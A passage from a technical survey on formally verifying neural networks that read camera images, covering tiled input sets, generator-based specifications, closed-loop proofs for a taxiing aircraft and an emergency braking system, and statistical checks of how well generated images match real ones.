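Yang and Rinard tried cell sizes from 0.05 to 0.8. Doubling the size from 0.1 to 0.2, which leaves a quarter as many cells, reduced the total time. Beyond 0.2 the total time rose again, because more neurons can be either on or off in a large cell and each optimisation problem takes longer. The error limits also get worse as the cells grow.

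### Could the tiles replace the network?

Tiler's boxes could serve as a second lookup table, as in ACAS Xu. A program would find a box that contains the new image and return the position of that box's cell. The upper half of every image is sky, so each box needs limits for only 512 pixels. At one byte per limit, the list would take about 1 GB.

If an image falls only into boxes from neighbouring cells, this table would give the offset to within a few tenths of a unit, while the network is sometimes wrong by 9 units. If the image falls into boxes from cells that are far apart, the table would return several candidate positions. The network is much smaller and does not have to search, so its purpose is again to save memory and time. With five parameters, the table would need about a million gigabytes, so it would not be a practical alternative to the network. The proof would be equally impractical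 because it requires going through the same list.

A box can contain images that the camera could not have taken, and Yang and Rinard write that they know of no computationally tractable way to tell these from real ones, even for their simple road. For an image that might not be real, they guarantee only that its box contains a real image for which the network's answer is correct within the tolerance, and that the network's answers for the two images are close. This is enough for estimating the camera's position, but not for testing whether an image belongs to X, which requires an exact answer.

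### Camera movement in a scanned room

The scenes in the MetaRoom benchmark are less artificial than the road. They are dense three-dimensional scans of indoor spaces, made up of coloured points. Projecting the points onto an imaginary camera shows what the room would look like from a new position. The networks have to recognise which of 20 kinds of object the camera is pointing at.

The specifications resemble Tiler's third step. Each is built by moving the camera along one axis or turning it around another, and recording the lowest and highest level that each colour value reaches. These limits form the input box. The verifier must prove that the network gives the same label throughout the box as at the camera's starting position. Unlike a norm ball, the box allows large changes at the edge of an object and almost none on a blank wall.

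Each box that Ladner and colleagues describe covers movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, so covering one metre along a single line would take about 50,000 boxes. A Tiler cell is about 5 mm wide, 250 times the width of a box. Verifiers could probably handle larger movements, since the winning tool decided nearly all the instances, but larger boxes would also contain more combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces.

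Tiler covers every camera position within wide limits, but only for a drawing of a road, while MetaRoom uses real rooms but covers only tiny camera movements around chosen positions. The scan also fixes everything except the camera, so moving a chair or switching off a lamp could produce images outside X even if the camera doesn't move.

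## Proofs over inputs produced by generative models

Yang and Rinard could prove an error limit for every view of their road because they had written down exactly how the road produces an image. Most scenes are too complicated for that. But a simulator or a camera can still supply thousands of pictures, each with a record of where the camera was, and a network can learn from these pairs to draw the picture that goes with a given position. The theorem to prove then has the same form as the one Girard-Satabin and colleagues state for simulators, with latent variables added:

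for every s in S and every z in Z, Φ(s, f(G(s, z))).

The state s could be a car's distance from a line, and the latent variables z represent everything else that can vary between images taken in the same state. G is now learned, while f is still the network and Φ is still the required relation between the state and the output. S and Z are usually boxes, so engineers can specify the input set in a line or two. The theorem covers only the images that G can generate, whether or not they resemble the camera's images.

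### What a generator saves and what it adds

A generative model helps mainly by leaving fewer inputs to split, because the number of pieces that branch and bound can produce grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting the ranges of two state variables into 128 intervals each gives 16,384 cells, which is manageable. Halving the range of each of the 128 pixels in a small runway image gives 2^128 boxes, or about 3 × 10^38. Verifiers for images therefore split on whether neurons are on or off, which works best when the input set is small enough that most neurons stay on or stay off throughout it.

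A generator also makes counterexamples easier to use. The verifier returns a state, such as "2.9 metres from the line, turned 8 degrees to the right", so the engineer can see where the network fails without interpreting a picture.

Adding a generator gives the verifier a larger network to analyze, because it has to bound the generator and the network under test together. Each extra layer can make the bounds looser. Generators also tend to end in a sigmoid or tanh function, which squeezes any number into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, to produce a valid pixel brightness. These functions are curved, whereas a ReLU consists of two straight pieces that a verifier can treat separately and exactly.

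Verifiers usually handle a curve by enclosing it between two straight lines. On the interval from 0 to 2, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−t) rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and the closest parallel lines that enclose it are 0.041 apart. The verifier must allow for every value between the lines, for every pixel, and the next layers can amplify this slack. Splitting the interval at 1 reduces the gap to 0.007 on the left half and 0.012 on the right. Since splitting everywhere would take too long, some verifiers first look for an input that could fail under the loose lines and run the real network on it. If the network handles that input correctly, the apparent failure came from the loose lines, and the verifier tightens them around that point.

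### Lane images drawn from a distance and an angle

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, applied the method to a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They collected 10,000 pictures in a driving simulator and reduced each to 16 by 16 pixels. The generator learned to produce such pictures from two numbers, the distance d in metres and the angle θ between the car and the marker. It has two layers of 64 ReLU units and a sigmoid output. The distance estimator averages blocks of four pixels and passes the result through 64 tanh units. These layer sizes imply about 8,600 parameters across the two networks, which is tiny even for 2020.

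The requirement was that the estimate is never off by more than 25 cm:

for every (d, θ) in the cell, |f(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25.

They cut the region from 3 metres to 37 cm on one side of the line, with angles from about −2 to 10 degrees, into a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each cell spans about 13 cm and half a degree. The verifier was dReal, a general solver for formulas with curved functions, which keeps splitting boxes until it finds an answer or reaches a preset precision. The results for the 400 cells were:

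| Result | Cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 218 | 55% |
| Counterexample found | 56 | 14% |
| Unknown | 126 | 32% |

The network failed when the car was close to the line and turned one way, and when it was almost 3 metres away and turned the other way. Engineers could collect more training pictures for those positions.

The calculation took 208 hours with up to five cells running at once, so the average cell used up to 2.6 hours of processing. Finding counterexamples took less time than finding proofs. Nearly a third of the cells remained unknown, although the scene had only two parameters and the networks were tiny. dReal accepts almost any kind of layer, but this generality makes it slower.

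In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added worn paint. They masked out a stripe of varying width in half of the training pictures, leaving a gap in the line, and had the generator learn a latent variable z for the gap. A learned latent variable can pick up anything that varies between pictures, including the distance. If changing z moved the line, d would no longer be the correct answer for the picture G(d, θ, z), and the verifier would report a fault in a network that had measured the distance correctly. They found that they had to keep the part of the model that learns z very small so that it could learn only the gap.

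Of the 242 cells in this experiment, dReal proved the property in 89, found counterexamples in 88 and left 65 unknown. The proofs are also weaker than in the first experiment, because the permitted error was 0.5 and the distances ranged only from −1 to −0.75. If both are in metres, an estimator that always answered −0.875 would pass in every cell. In that case the counterexamples are more informative than the proofs, because they show that the network did worse in those cells than a constant answer would have.

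### Variations of one given picture

A generator can also start from a picture that the user supplies and learn only how such pictures vary. In the competition's distribution-shift benchmark, which the developers of the verifier Marabou proposed, the generator takes a handwritten digit and a few latent variables and returns the same digit sheared (slanted to one side). Like a small shift, shearing turns some pixels from black to white, so a norm ball small enough to verify would not contain the slanted digit.

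For each digit, another network estimates the typical shear, and the input set is a ball of latent values around that estimate. The classifier must correctly label every image the generator produces from this ball. The combined network has 792 inputs, of which 784 are presumably the pixels of the fixed digit, so only about eight numbers vary.

According to Ladner and colleagues, six tools decided all 72 instances in 2026, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other eight. The time limit averaged five minutes per instance. The benchmark's networks contain sigmoid functions, so sigmoids no longer prevent the leading tools from deciding instances at this scale. Even SuperSimple, a basic tool that never splits the input set, proved 53 of the 64.

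Like a norm ball, though, each of these input sets is defined for one example. The label also comes from the original digit, so the specification is correct only if the generator never turns one digit into another. Shear rarely does this, but a generator that learned a broader kind of variation might.

Katz and colleagues cite a narrower use of the same idea. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev verified a face classifier along line segments in a generator's latent space, to check whether turning the head changed the classifier's answer. A segment has only one free parameter. If the generator and the classifier use only ReLU units, the output along the segment consists of straight pieces, which a verifier can in principle follow exactly. The segment contains infinitely many pictures, but they cover only a small part of the ways a face can vary.

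### Steering an aircraft down the runway

In all these examples, the network takes one image and produces one output. When a controller acts on that output, its action changes the next image, so a small error can grow or cancel out. Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway requires analyzing this loop over many steps.

The taxiing controller of Katz and colleagues steers a small aircraft moving at 5 metres per second. The network estimates the sideways position p and the heading error θ from a camera on the wing, and a fixed rule converts these into a steering angle:

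φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

To replace the camera, they took 10,000 pictures in a flight simulator along 200 metres of runway and used them to train a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN. A cGAN has a generator, which produces a picture for a given state, and a second network, which classifies pictures as generated or real. Training them against each other improves both. The first generator produced good pictures but used layers that most verifiers of the time could not handle, so they trained a simpler network to reproduce its pictures. This network has four layers of 256 ReLU units and about 232,000 parameters.

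Another attempt used adversarial training for the simple network from the start. The network then produced only images of the runway between the centre-line dashes, so a proof using it would not have covered any image showing a dash.

They also changed Z after looking at the first results. The generator often drew flawed pictures when a latent variable was near either end of its range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the latent square from the proof. They report that the remaining pictures matched the training data nearly as well. The example shows that choosing the input set takes some judgement, even when the final specification is just a box.

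The closed-loop proof has three steps:

1. Cut the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller can choose, over all states in the cell and all latent values.
2. Use these angles and the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could occupy one time step later.
3. Follow these links from cell to cell. If no chain of links from a starting cell leads off the runway, that start is safe.

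The controller passed for every sideways position on the runway as long as the initial heading error was reasonably small. In the cells that failed, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn. The result for these cells is inconclusive because the links between cells include some moves that the aircraft cannot make.

The second result covers any start on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the set of cells the aircraft could occupy shrinks to a small region near the centre line. The set then stays the same at every later step, so the guarantee holds for as long as the aircraft keeps taxiing. Simulation could not establish this, because each run follows one path for a limited time. Katz and colleagues do not report how long the verification took.

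### How overestimates build up in a loop

The cells don't capture everything the controller does. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line, its heading is off by up to 6 degrees either way, and the network estimates both correctly. The steering angle is then −0.44θ, or up to 2.64 degrees against the error. At this speed and wheelbase, the heading changes in one second by about the steering angle, so the error shrinks by almost half, to 0.56θ, or at most 3.4 degrees. But a calculation that keeps only the two ranges has to add the largest steering angle to the largest heading error, so the error appears to grow to 6 + 2.64, or 8.6 degrees.

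Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this the one-step error. They avoid it by adding the equations of motion to the joined network as another layer, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly and keeps track of which heading goes with which steering angle. This can fail because the equations here involve a tangent, which has no finite bound if the verifier's loose bounds on the steering angle reach 90 degrees. For moderately sized ReLU networks, they therefore also offer a slower method that computes the network's possible outputs exactly and then approximates the motion by a straight line plus an error term.

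The original method also introduces a multi-step error, because it rounds the result outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues reduce this error by unrolling the loop. They chain several copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one network and bound its output in a single query. Each copy needs its own latent variables, since the scene can change between pictures. Five steps of the taxiing problem would have 2 state variables and 10 latent variables, so the advantage of having few inputs shrinks as more steps are unrolled.

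On the taxiing problem, the computed region in which the aircraft could end up was 175% larger with the original method than with the new one. The new method could therefore verify cases in which the original failed, with the same controller and generator.

A benchmark based on the same aircraft, LinearizeNN, shows how routine the individual queries have become. Its proposers had approximated the controller by many small linear models, and each instance asks whether the joined network stays within a fixed margin of one of them:

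Ax + b + l ≤ f(G(x)) ≤ Ax + b + u,

where x contains the two state variables and two latent variables, and l and u set the margin. In the 2026 results, nine tools gave the correct answer for all 60 instances, of which 59 hold and one fails. The average time limit was 15 minutes, for a network more than 20 times the size of the lane-marker system that had kept dReal busy for hours per cell. The comparison is rough, because the properties and the types of layer differ.

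One of the nine, SobolBox, only samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs, so its claims that a property holds are not proofs. A benchmark on which sampling gives the right answer every time is a weak test of a verifier's precision. SobolBox did worse on cGAN, another generator benchmark, where the organisers penalised two of its 21 answers.

### Emergency braking

The hardest published test of the method is an emergency braking system, in which a car drives towards a stationary obstacle and has to stop before reaching it. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image, and a second uses this estimate and the car's speed to choose how hard to brake, 20 times per second. The test covers distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and the verifier has to follow each cell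 for up to 238 steps.

Cai and colleagues found that the original taxiing method could not prove a single state of this system safe. Their own method could, but it left many cells undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, then decided every cell with the same generator:

| Pictures and method | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Can crash | Undecided |
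|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai's method | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, Akinwande's method | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, Akinwande's method | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the crashes in the third column of results are unavoidable. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so from speed v it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop, or 57 metres from top speed. In about 32% of the grid, the car is too fast or too close for any controller to prevent a crash, and 35% of the cells contain a crash. A cell also counts as failed even if only one state in it fails. The controller probably causes only a small fraction of the failures.

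Akinwande and colleagues start with the analysis that needs the least computation and use more demanding ones only on the cells that remain. Random simulation finds the crashes. For the other cells, the verifier computes forwards which states the car could reach. If the bounds are too loose, it tightens them or splits the cell. This proved 2,759 cells. Unrolling the loop, which had helped with the taxiing aircraft, proved only three more, and the researchers have not worked out why.

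The verifier obtained the remaining 3,774 proofs by also working backwards, much as Bak and Tran did with colliding aircraft. It computes the states from which the car could still hit the obstacle and shows that they do not overlap with the states the car could reach from the starting cell. Each half of the calculation covers fewer steps, so the overestimates build up less. The cells that the earlier method had proved took less than 10 GPU-hours. Nearly all the remaining time was spent on the cells it had left undecided, which took about 16 minutes each.

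However, the complete result covers very little variation in the scene. The grey generator has four latent variables, and the specification lets each vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. If the generator had been trained with latent variables between −1 and 1, as the taxiing generator was, these ranges would cover one hundred-millionth of the latent space. The proof then mostly covers one typical image for each distance. Since the latent variables have no physical meaning, nobody can tell which weather or lighting conditions the ranges include.

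### A generator built for the verifier

For the colour pictures, Akinwande and colleagues trained a generator whose one latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 degrees at the horizon to 90 degrees directly overhead. The generator also takes the car's distance and speed as inputs, and it outputs the corresponding view. They call it a world model, a term for networks that learn to produce the observations of an environment. A proof over the latent variable's whole range covers every height of the sun, as the generator draws it.

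They also designed it to be easy to verify. Its first part draws the scene from the state alone. The sun's height then only rescales and shifts the brightness patterns in the result, so it can change how the scene looks but can barely move the obstacle. This addresses the same problem that Serrano and colleagues had with their broken line.

Rescaling means multiplying two quantities that both vary, which standard bounding methods for networks don't cover directly. But if x is at least a and y is at least b, then (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, and therefore

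xy ≥ ay + bx − ab.

The right-hand side contains no product of x and y, so the verifier can use it as a linear lower bound. Similar inequalities give the upper bounds.

The world model has about 29,000 parameters and takes half a minute to train. The colour generator released by Cai and colleagues has 3.9 million, and the resulting verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 data-centre GPU. The smaller model also reproduces unseen simulator images more accurately. A generator for one simple scene evidently doesn't need millions of parameters, and much of the earlier difficulty came from using one that was larger than necessary.

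With this model, the procedure decided 82% of the cells. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. These unanalysed cells may well be the difficult ones, since on the grey benchmark the last fifth of the cells took more than five times as long as the first four-fifths. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the complete colour benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

The specification also covers situations that cannot happen. The sun stayed still in the training runs, but the proof lets its height change freely at every step, so it could jump from the horizon to the zenith within a twentieth of a second. A proof under these conditions covers steady sunlight, but a reported crash might depend on such jumps, and the verifier does extra work to rule out such crashes. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their bounds hold despite rounding errors in the software that computes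 them.

### How large the pictures and networks can be

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the problem involves a single picture and no control loop. The competition's cGAN benchmark joins a generator of road scenes to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. Kaulen and colleagues list networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters and pictures of up to 64 by 64 pixels. Some of the networks are vision transformers, whose attention layers compare different parts of the picture. In 2026 the two best tools each decided 20 of the 21 instances, with an average time limit of 17 minutes.

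These instances restrict the distance and the four latent variables to small ranges, so each one covers a small group of similar pictures. Twelve of the 20 answers were counterexamples, meaning pictures for which the estimated distance differs too much from the distance given to the generator. The fault could lie in either network. This suits the proposers, who want to test generators, but someone verifying a braking system would have to look at the picture to find out whether the estimator was wrong or the generator had drawn the vehicle in the wrong place.

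Attention is still expensive to verify in a control loop. For the colour braking system, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's attention-based distance estimator with a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. They then compared three estimators on a block of cells, with 10 GPU-hours for each:

| Distance estimator | Parameters | Cells proved | Average error |
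|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 38 cm |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 38 cm |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 17 cm |

The most accurate estimator was also by far the hardest to verify. Choosing the convolutional estimator to make the proof easier would more than double the average error. The system might still be safe, because the proof accounts for these errors, but only for images like those the generator produces.

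The colour pictures in the braking system contain 3,072 values, compared with about 6 million in a single frame of high-definition video. A generator keeps the number of free variables small at any resolution, but both the generator and the network that processes its pictures have to grow to handle finer detail. The scenes are also simple, with one stationary obstacle and, in the colour version, one changing condition, the height of the sun. Adding rain, other vehicles or pedestrians would require a larger generator and more latent variables to split.

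## Tests of whether generated inputs match real ones

The emergency-braking proofs of Akinwande and colleagues hold for images produced by a generator. They may not hold for a real car if its camera images differ from the generated ones. The verifier doesn't check for such differences, so researchers have to test for them separately.

### Omitted images and unreal images

A generator can omit real inputs, and then the proof doesn't cover them. It can also produce unreal inputs, and then the verifier may report failures that never happen in use.

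The two-pixel camera can illustrate both errors. So far, its optics have ensured that x1 + x2 = 1. Suppose instead that each pixel looks at a different lamp, and that one lamp always dimmed as the other brightened while the engineers collected pictures, so all their pictures still satisfy x1 + x2 = 1. A generator trained on these pictures learns G(z) = (z, 1 − z). The verifier proves, as before, that N(G(z)) is at least 0.3 for every z from 0.7 to 1. The proof is valid, but then somebody turns both lamps up, the camera takes the picture (0.7, 1), and the network outputs 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

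This picture was a spurious counterexample when the optics ruled it out, but it is now a real failure. The network and the property are the same, and the only change is in the facts about the lamps, which the verifier has no access to.

A generator can also make the opposite error and produce inputs that never occur. For the camera whose pixels always add to 1, suppose the generator is G(z, w) = (z, 1 − z + w), where the latent variable w should always be zero. If w can reach 0.7, the generator can produce (0.7, 1), and the engineers waste time on a failure that cannot occur. If w can reach only 0.5, the generator still produces unreal pictures, but the network's smallest output is 0.1, so the verifier reports a proof, which also covers the real pictures, where w = 0.

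Omitting real inputs is a more dangerous error than generating unrealistic ones, because the verifier can return "proved" and nobody has a reason to look further. An unrealistic input can cause a false alarm, but somebody can inspect the image that triggered it. Katz and colleagues found both errors in their study of a taxiing aircraft, where one generator never produced a centre-line dash and another produced flawed images near the ends of its latent range.

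### Human ratings and random samples

Fijalkow and Gupta tested image classifiers on digits drawn by generators, with a separate generator G_c for each digit c. They call a classifier C "globally correct" if, for every digit,

P( C(G_c(x)) = c ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where x is a latent vector drawn at random from a bell curve and δ is the tolerated share of errors. Their definition of global robustness is stricter:

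P( for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, C(G_c(x′)) = c ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A verifier can check the condition inside the brackets for one small ball of latent vectors at a time. Repeating this query at 10,000 random points estimates the probability outside the brackets to within about one percentage point. A single query took up to a few minutes in 2019, and at one minute each, 10,000 queries would take about a week. Fijalkow and Gupta therefore measured only correctness, and searched for pairs of nearby latent vectors that produce digits the classifier labels differently. They found such pairs in less than a minute.

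To test whether the generated digits were realistic, five people examined 100 of them. They correctly identified 96, and the other four were misidentified or judged "rubbish". All five people rated 63 of the digits as near-perfect. Because the sample was small, the true share of unrecognisable digits could be from about 1% to 10%.

They then compared classifiers on the usual test images, on a generator trained on standard data, and on an "augmented" generator whose training data also included rotated, slanted and shifted digits. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct labels:

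| Classifier | Test images | Standard generator | Augmented generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training | 99.79 | 98.89 | 92.82 |
| Large, standard training | 99.80 | 99.38 | 93.80 |
| Small, augmented training | 99.90 | 97.84 | 95.20 |
| Large, augmented training | 99.84 | 99.25 | 97.66 |

All four classifiers score almost perfectly on the test images, but their scores differ more on images from the augmented generator. The paper reports no separate ratings for that generator, so illegible digits may explain part of the drop to 93%. But training the large classifier on augmented data raised its score on the same generator from 93.80% to 97.66%, so illegible digits probably account for less than half of its original errors.

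The scores would mean little if they depended on which images the generator happened to train on. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two generators on disjoint halves of a larger collection, with about 17,000 images of each digit in each half, and got nearly the same results from both. This rules out an accident of sampling, but both generators could still omit the same inputs, because they had the same design and their training images came from the same collection. Two generators trained on different pictures of the lamps would also give similar results, and neither would produce (0.7, 1). The training data do matter, since adding rotated and shifted digits to the generator's data lowered the standard classifiers' scores in the table by about six points.

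### What sampling leaves open and what a proof leaves open

Sampling only requires running the networks, so it works however large they are. It estimates how often failures occur but can miss rare ones. If 10,000 random pictures produce no failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.03%, or one picture in 3,300. The braking system processes 20 pictures per second, so at that failure rate it would misread one about every three minutes.

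A proof rules out rare failures as well as common ones, but it doesn't show how often failures occur. The verifier returns a counterexample whether the network fails on half of the latent box or only in a corner that the generator almost never uses. Serrano and colleagues present their proofs as an advance on the random search of Fijalkow and Gupta because the proofs cover infinitely many pictures. They are right, but an engineer deciding what to fix first would also want to know which failures are common.

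*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for bounding the probability that a network is safe. The method splits the input space into boxes, and a verifier classifies each box as entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided. Because the inputs follow a known bell curve, each box's probability is easy to calculate. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 96% and the unsafe ones 1%, the network is safe with a probability between 96% and 99%. The method keeps splitting the most probable undecided box until this range is narrow enough. It was tested on networks such as ACAS Xu, not on generators, but the latent inputs of many generators follow the same kind of curve.

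All these probabilities are still about the generator's pictures. To say anything about the camera, one has to compare the two.

### Two conditions for a learned set of variations

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed two conditions that a learned set of variations should meet. They start from pairs of images, x and x̃, where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same room under different lighting. A generator g learns to produce the change from a latent vector z, and the set of variations of x is

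S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The "necessary subset" condition, which guards against omissions, holds with error δ if the generated set S(x) contains a picture within distance δ of the real picture x̃. Wong and Kolter measure this error by searching the latent ball for the closest match. The "sufficient likelihood" condition requires x̃ to be reasonably probable under random draws of z, and they measure it by averaging the error over such draws.

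The first condition is easy to meet on its own, because the set of all pixel arrays contains every real picture. That set does badly on the second condition, because nearly every draw from it would be noise. A set with a few unreal pictures among many good ones can meet both conditions and still cause false alarms.

The errors on test images were:

| Variation | Closest match | Average random draw |
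|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotated, shifted or slanted | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Small photographs with blur, fog or similar corruption | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Indoor and other scenes under 25 kinds of lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 |

The random draws do worse because a randomly chosen kind of lighting is rarely the one in x̃. If the errors are mean squared differences on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 means that a typical pixel is off by √0.005, or about 0.07, which is 18 brightness steps out of 255. Even if the match looks good to a person, the real picture is not in the set, so a proof over the set does not strictly cover it.

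A possible remedy is to add a norm ball around every generated picture, wide enough to reach the nearest real one. Katz and colleagues mention combining generators with pixel noise as future work. The balls would have to be wide, though, because a typical error is 18 steps, while many competition benchmarks use a radius of one or two.

The radius ε also affects how much the set omits. For the corrupted photographs, Wong and Kolter chose three radii so that the ball contained 25%, 50% and 75% of the latent codes for real corruptions. The largest ball left out a quarter of the codes, although a point inside it may produce a picture similar to an omitted one.

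They also prove that a common type of generator, the conditional variational autoencoder, meets both conditions if its training goes well enough. During training, one part of this model takes both pictures and encodes the change as a latent vector, and another part reconstructs the changed picture from that vector. The theorems derive limits on the two errors from the model's training score. A perfect score would bring the error of the closest match to zero, but they note that real models may never reach that score. Robey (2024) relies on this result in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* to justify proofs over learned variations. The result applies to changes like those in the pairs and gives no limit for a kind of lighting that nobody photographed.

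Some indirect evidence suggests that the learned set contains more than the training examples. A classifier trained on the worst variations in the set labelled 89.9% of photographs correctly under three kinds of corruption absent from training, compared with 85.0% for a classifier trained directly on the corrupted photographs. But the method needs pairs of photographs, each an original and a changed version. These are easy to collect for lighting but hard to imagine for pedestrians, because no photograph of a pedestrian is a changed version of all the others.

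### Distance from real images to generated ones

Researchers who build generative models often report precision and recall. Precision measures how closely the generated images resemble real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety in the real images the generator reproduces. Low precision leads to false alarms, and low recall means that verification misses some real inputs. Serrano and colleagues discuss both measures but did not calculate them for their lane images. They report an average structural similarity of 0.823 between original and generated images, on a scale where identical images score 1. The average can hide a few images that the generator reproduces badly.

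Katz and colleagues developed a recall measure for the taxiing aircraft. For each of their 10,000 runway pictures, they kept the aircraft's position and heading fixed and used a verifier to find the latent values that give the closest generated picture. Recall is the share of pictures whose closest match lies within a chosen distance. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel changed from black to white, or that all 128 pixels are off by about 0.09. In the worst match for the generator they chose, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. The generator without centre-line dashes scored clearly worse, so the measure detected a known omission.

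Testing the generator against the 10,000 pictures would not detect every omission, because it was also trained on them. A generator that had memorised them would get a perfect score even if the pictures it produced in between them made no sense. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing their world model's output with frames not used in training.

The taxiing pictures were also simulator images, which according to Cai and colleagues were reduced from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey. The recall measure compares these reduced images with the final generator's output, so it doesn't measure the difference between the simulator and an actual runway.

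Pixel distance is also an imperfect measure, because a few wrong pixels can greatly affect the steering network's output while a uniform change in brightness may not affect it at all. Katz and colleagues therefore also compared the network's estimates on simulator pictures and generated ones, and found similar errors. Simulated taxi runs from nine starting positions looked much the same with either source of pictures. These checks are more relevant to the proof than pixel distance, but they cover only a sample of situations.

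*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) argues that the gap between a generative world model and reality is "immeasurable", because the model produces futures that nobody has recorded. Engineers can compare the results of a conventional simulator with reference data and report the difference. The claim is right about unrecorded situations, which are often the ones for which people want a proof, but it is too strong for a runway, where anyone can take more photographs and look for the nearest generated match.

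### Bounding the gap with conformal prediction

For safety, the difference between a generated image and a real one matters less than how it affects what the aircraft or car does. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can bound this effect. It takes a list of past errors and returns a number that the next error will stay below with a chosen probability.

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, use it without a generator. (Yuang Geng, the first author, is not the Geng who proposed activation patterns.) They object that nobody can guarantee how a generator relates to reality. They train small controllers, which a verifier can handle, to imitate the controller that uses images. The small controllers read the system's state directly, such as a car's position and speed. The researchers then run both kinds of controller from the same random starting points and record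 the largest distance between the two paths in each run.

For each small region of starting points they used 60 runs and a target of 95%. The method sorts the 60 distances from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank

⌈(60 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = ⌈57.95⌉ = 58,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The bound is thus the third-largest distance. If the next run is like the first 60, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined ranking. It falls in the lowest 58 with a probability of 58/61, or 95.1%.

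Suppose that the third-largest distance is 0.3 metres, and that the verifier has proved that the small controller keeps the car at least 0.5 metres from a wall for every start in the region. Then the image-based controller keeps the car at least 0.2 metres away with a probability of at least 95%. This conclusion is about a random start rather than every start, which Geng and colleagues acknowledge "downgrades the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification".

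The 95% is also an average over all possible sets of 60 runs. About one such set in twenty gives a bound that holds for less than 90% of future runs. Getting any bound takes at least 19 runs for a 95% target, 999 for 99.9%, and 999,999 for a failure probability of one in a million.

### From an error bound to a probable proof

Two later papers apply the method to the network that interprets the images: Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, and Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Both write the network's output as

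y = g(x) + v,

where x is the state, g(x) is the correct reading and v is the error. Recorded runs provide a bound H(x) on the size of v. The verifier then computes all the states that the system could reach if v took any value within the bound.

The proof covers all errors within the bound, so the system can leave this set of states only if v exceeds the bound at some point in the run. If that happens in at most 5% of runs, the real system stays inside the set in at least 95% of them. Because this method uses no generator and the verifier never processes pixels, Geng and colleagues could use images of 400 by 600 pixels, far larger than any in the generator proofs.

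The bound has to hold for a whole run. The simplest approach is to divide the permitted 5% among the time steps. With 90 steps, each gets 0.056%, and getting any bound takes about 1,800 runs. The two papers instead divide the states into a few regions, because errors depend on the situation (a fast-moving camera takes blurred pictures, for example). With seven regions, each gets 0.05/7, or 0.71%. If 1,500 runs all pass through a region, the bound there is the tenth-largest error.

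Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of a car trying to climb a hill and used half of them to test their error bounds. The errors stayed within the bounds in 94.7% to 96.1% of the test runs, close to the target of 95%. With seven regions, the computed set of reachable states was about a fifth smaller than with the best earlier method, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. In a second experiment, with a small racing car that senses its distance from the walls with a laser, they could guarantee a clearance of about 21 cm at the same 95% level.

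### When the calibration data differ from reality

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration runs and the future runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. The future runs must therefore have the same controller, mix of starting points and visual conditions as the calibration runs. In the hill experiment, the network was trained on clear pictures and then given blurred ones, which Geng and colleagues describe as a distribution shift, but the calibration runs also used blurred pictures. The experiment shows that the bounds can account for a network's poor performance on unfamiliar pictures if the engineers calibrate on pictures of that kind.

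*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) shows that a guarantee can fail when generated inputs don't match real ones. The task is to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from a picture. When the bounds were calibrated on synthetic images, the guarantee failed on real ones. In many of the failures, the method returned a plausible-looking range of answers that did not include the true one, so a user would have had no warning.

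The paper uses a learned translation to make the synthetic images look like real ones, then calibrates on the translated images. This restored coverage in the experiments, but without a formal guarantee. The remaining loss of coverage depends on how much the errors on translated images differ from those on real images, and measuring that difference requires real images with known answers. Even the "real" images in these tests showed a model spacecraft in a laboratory, not a spacecraft in orbit.

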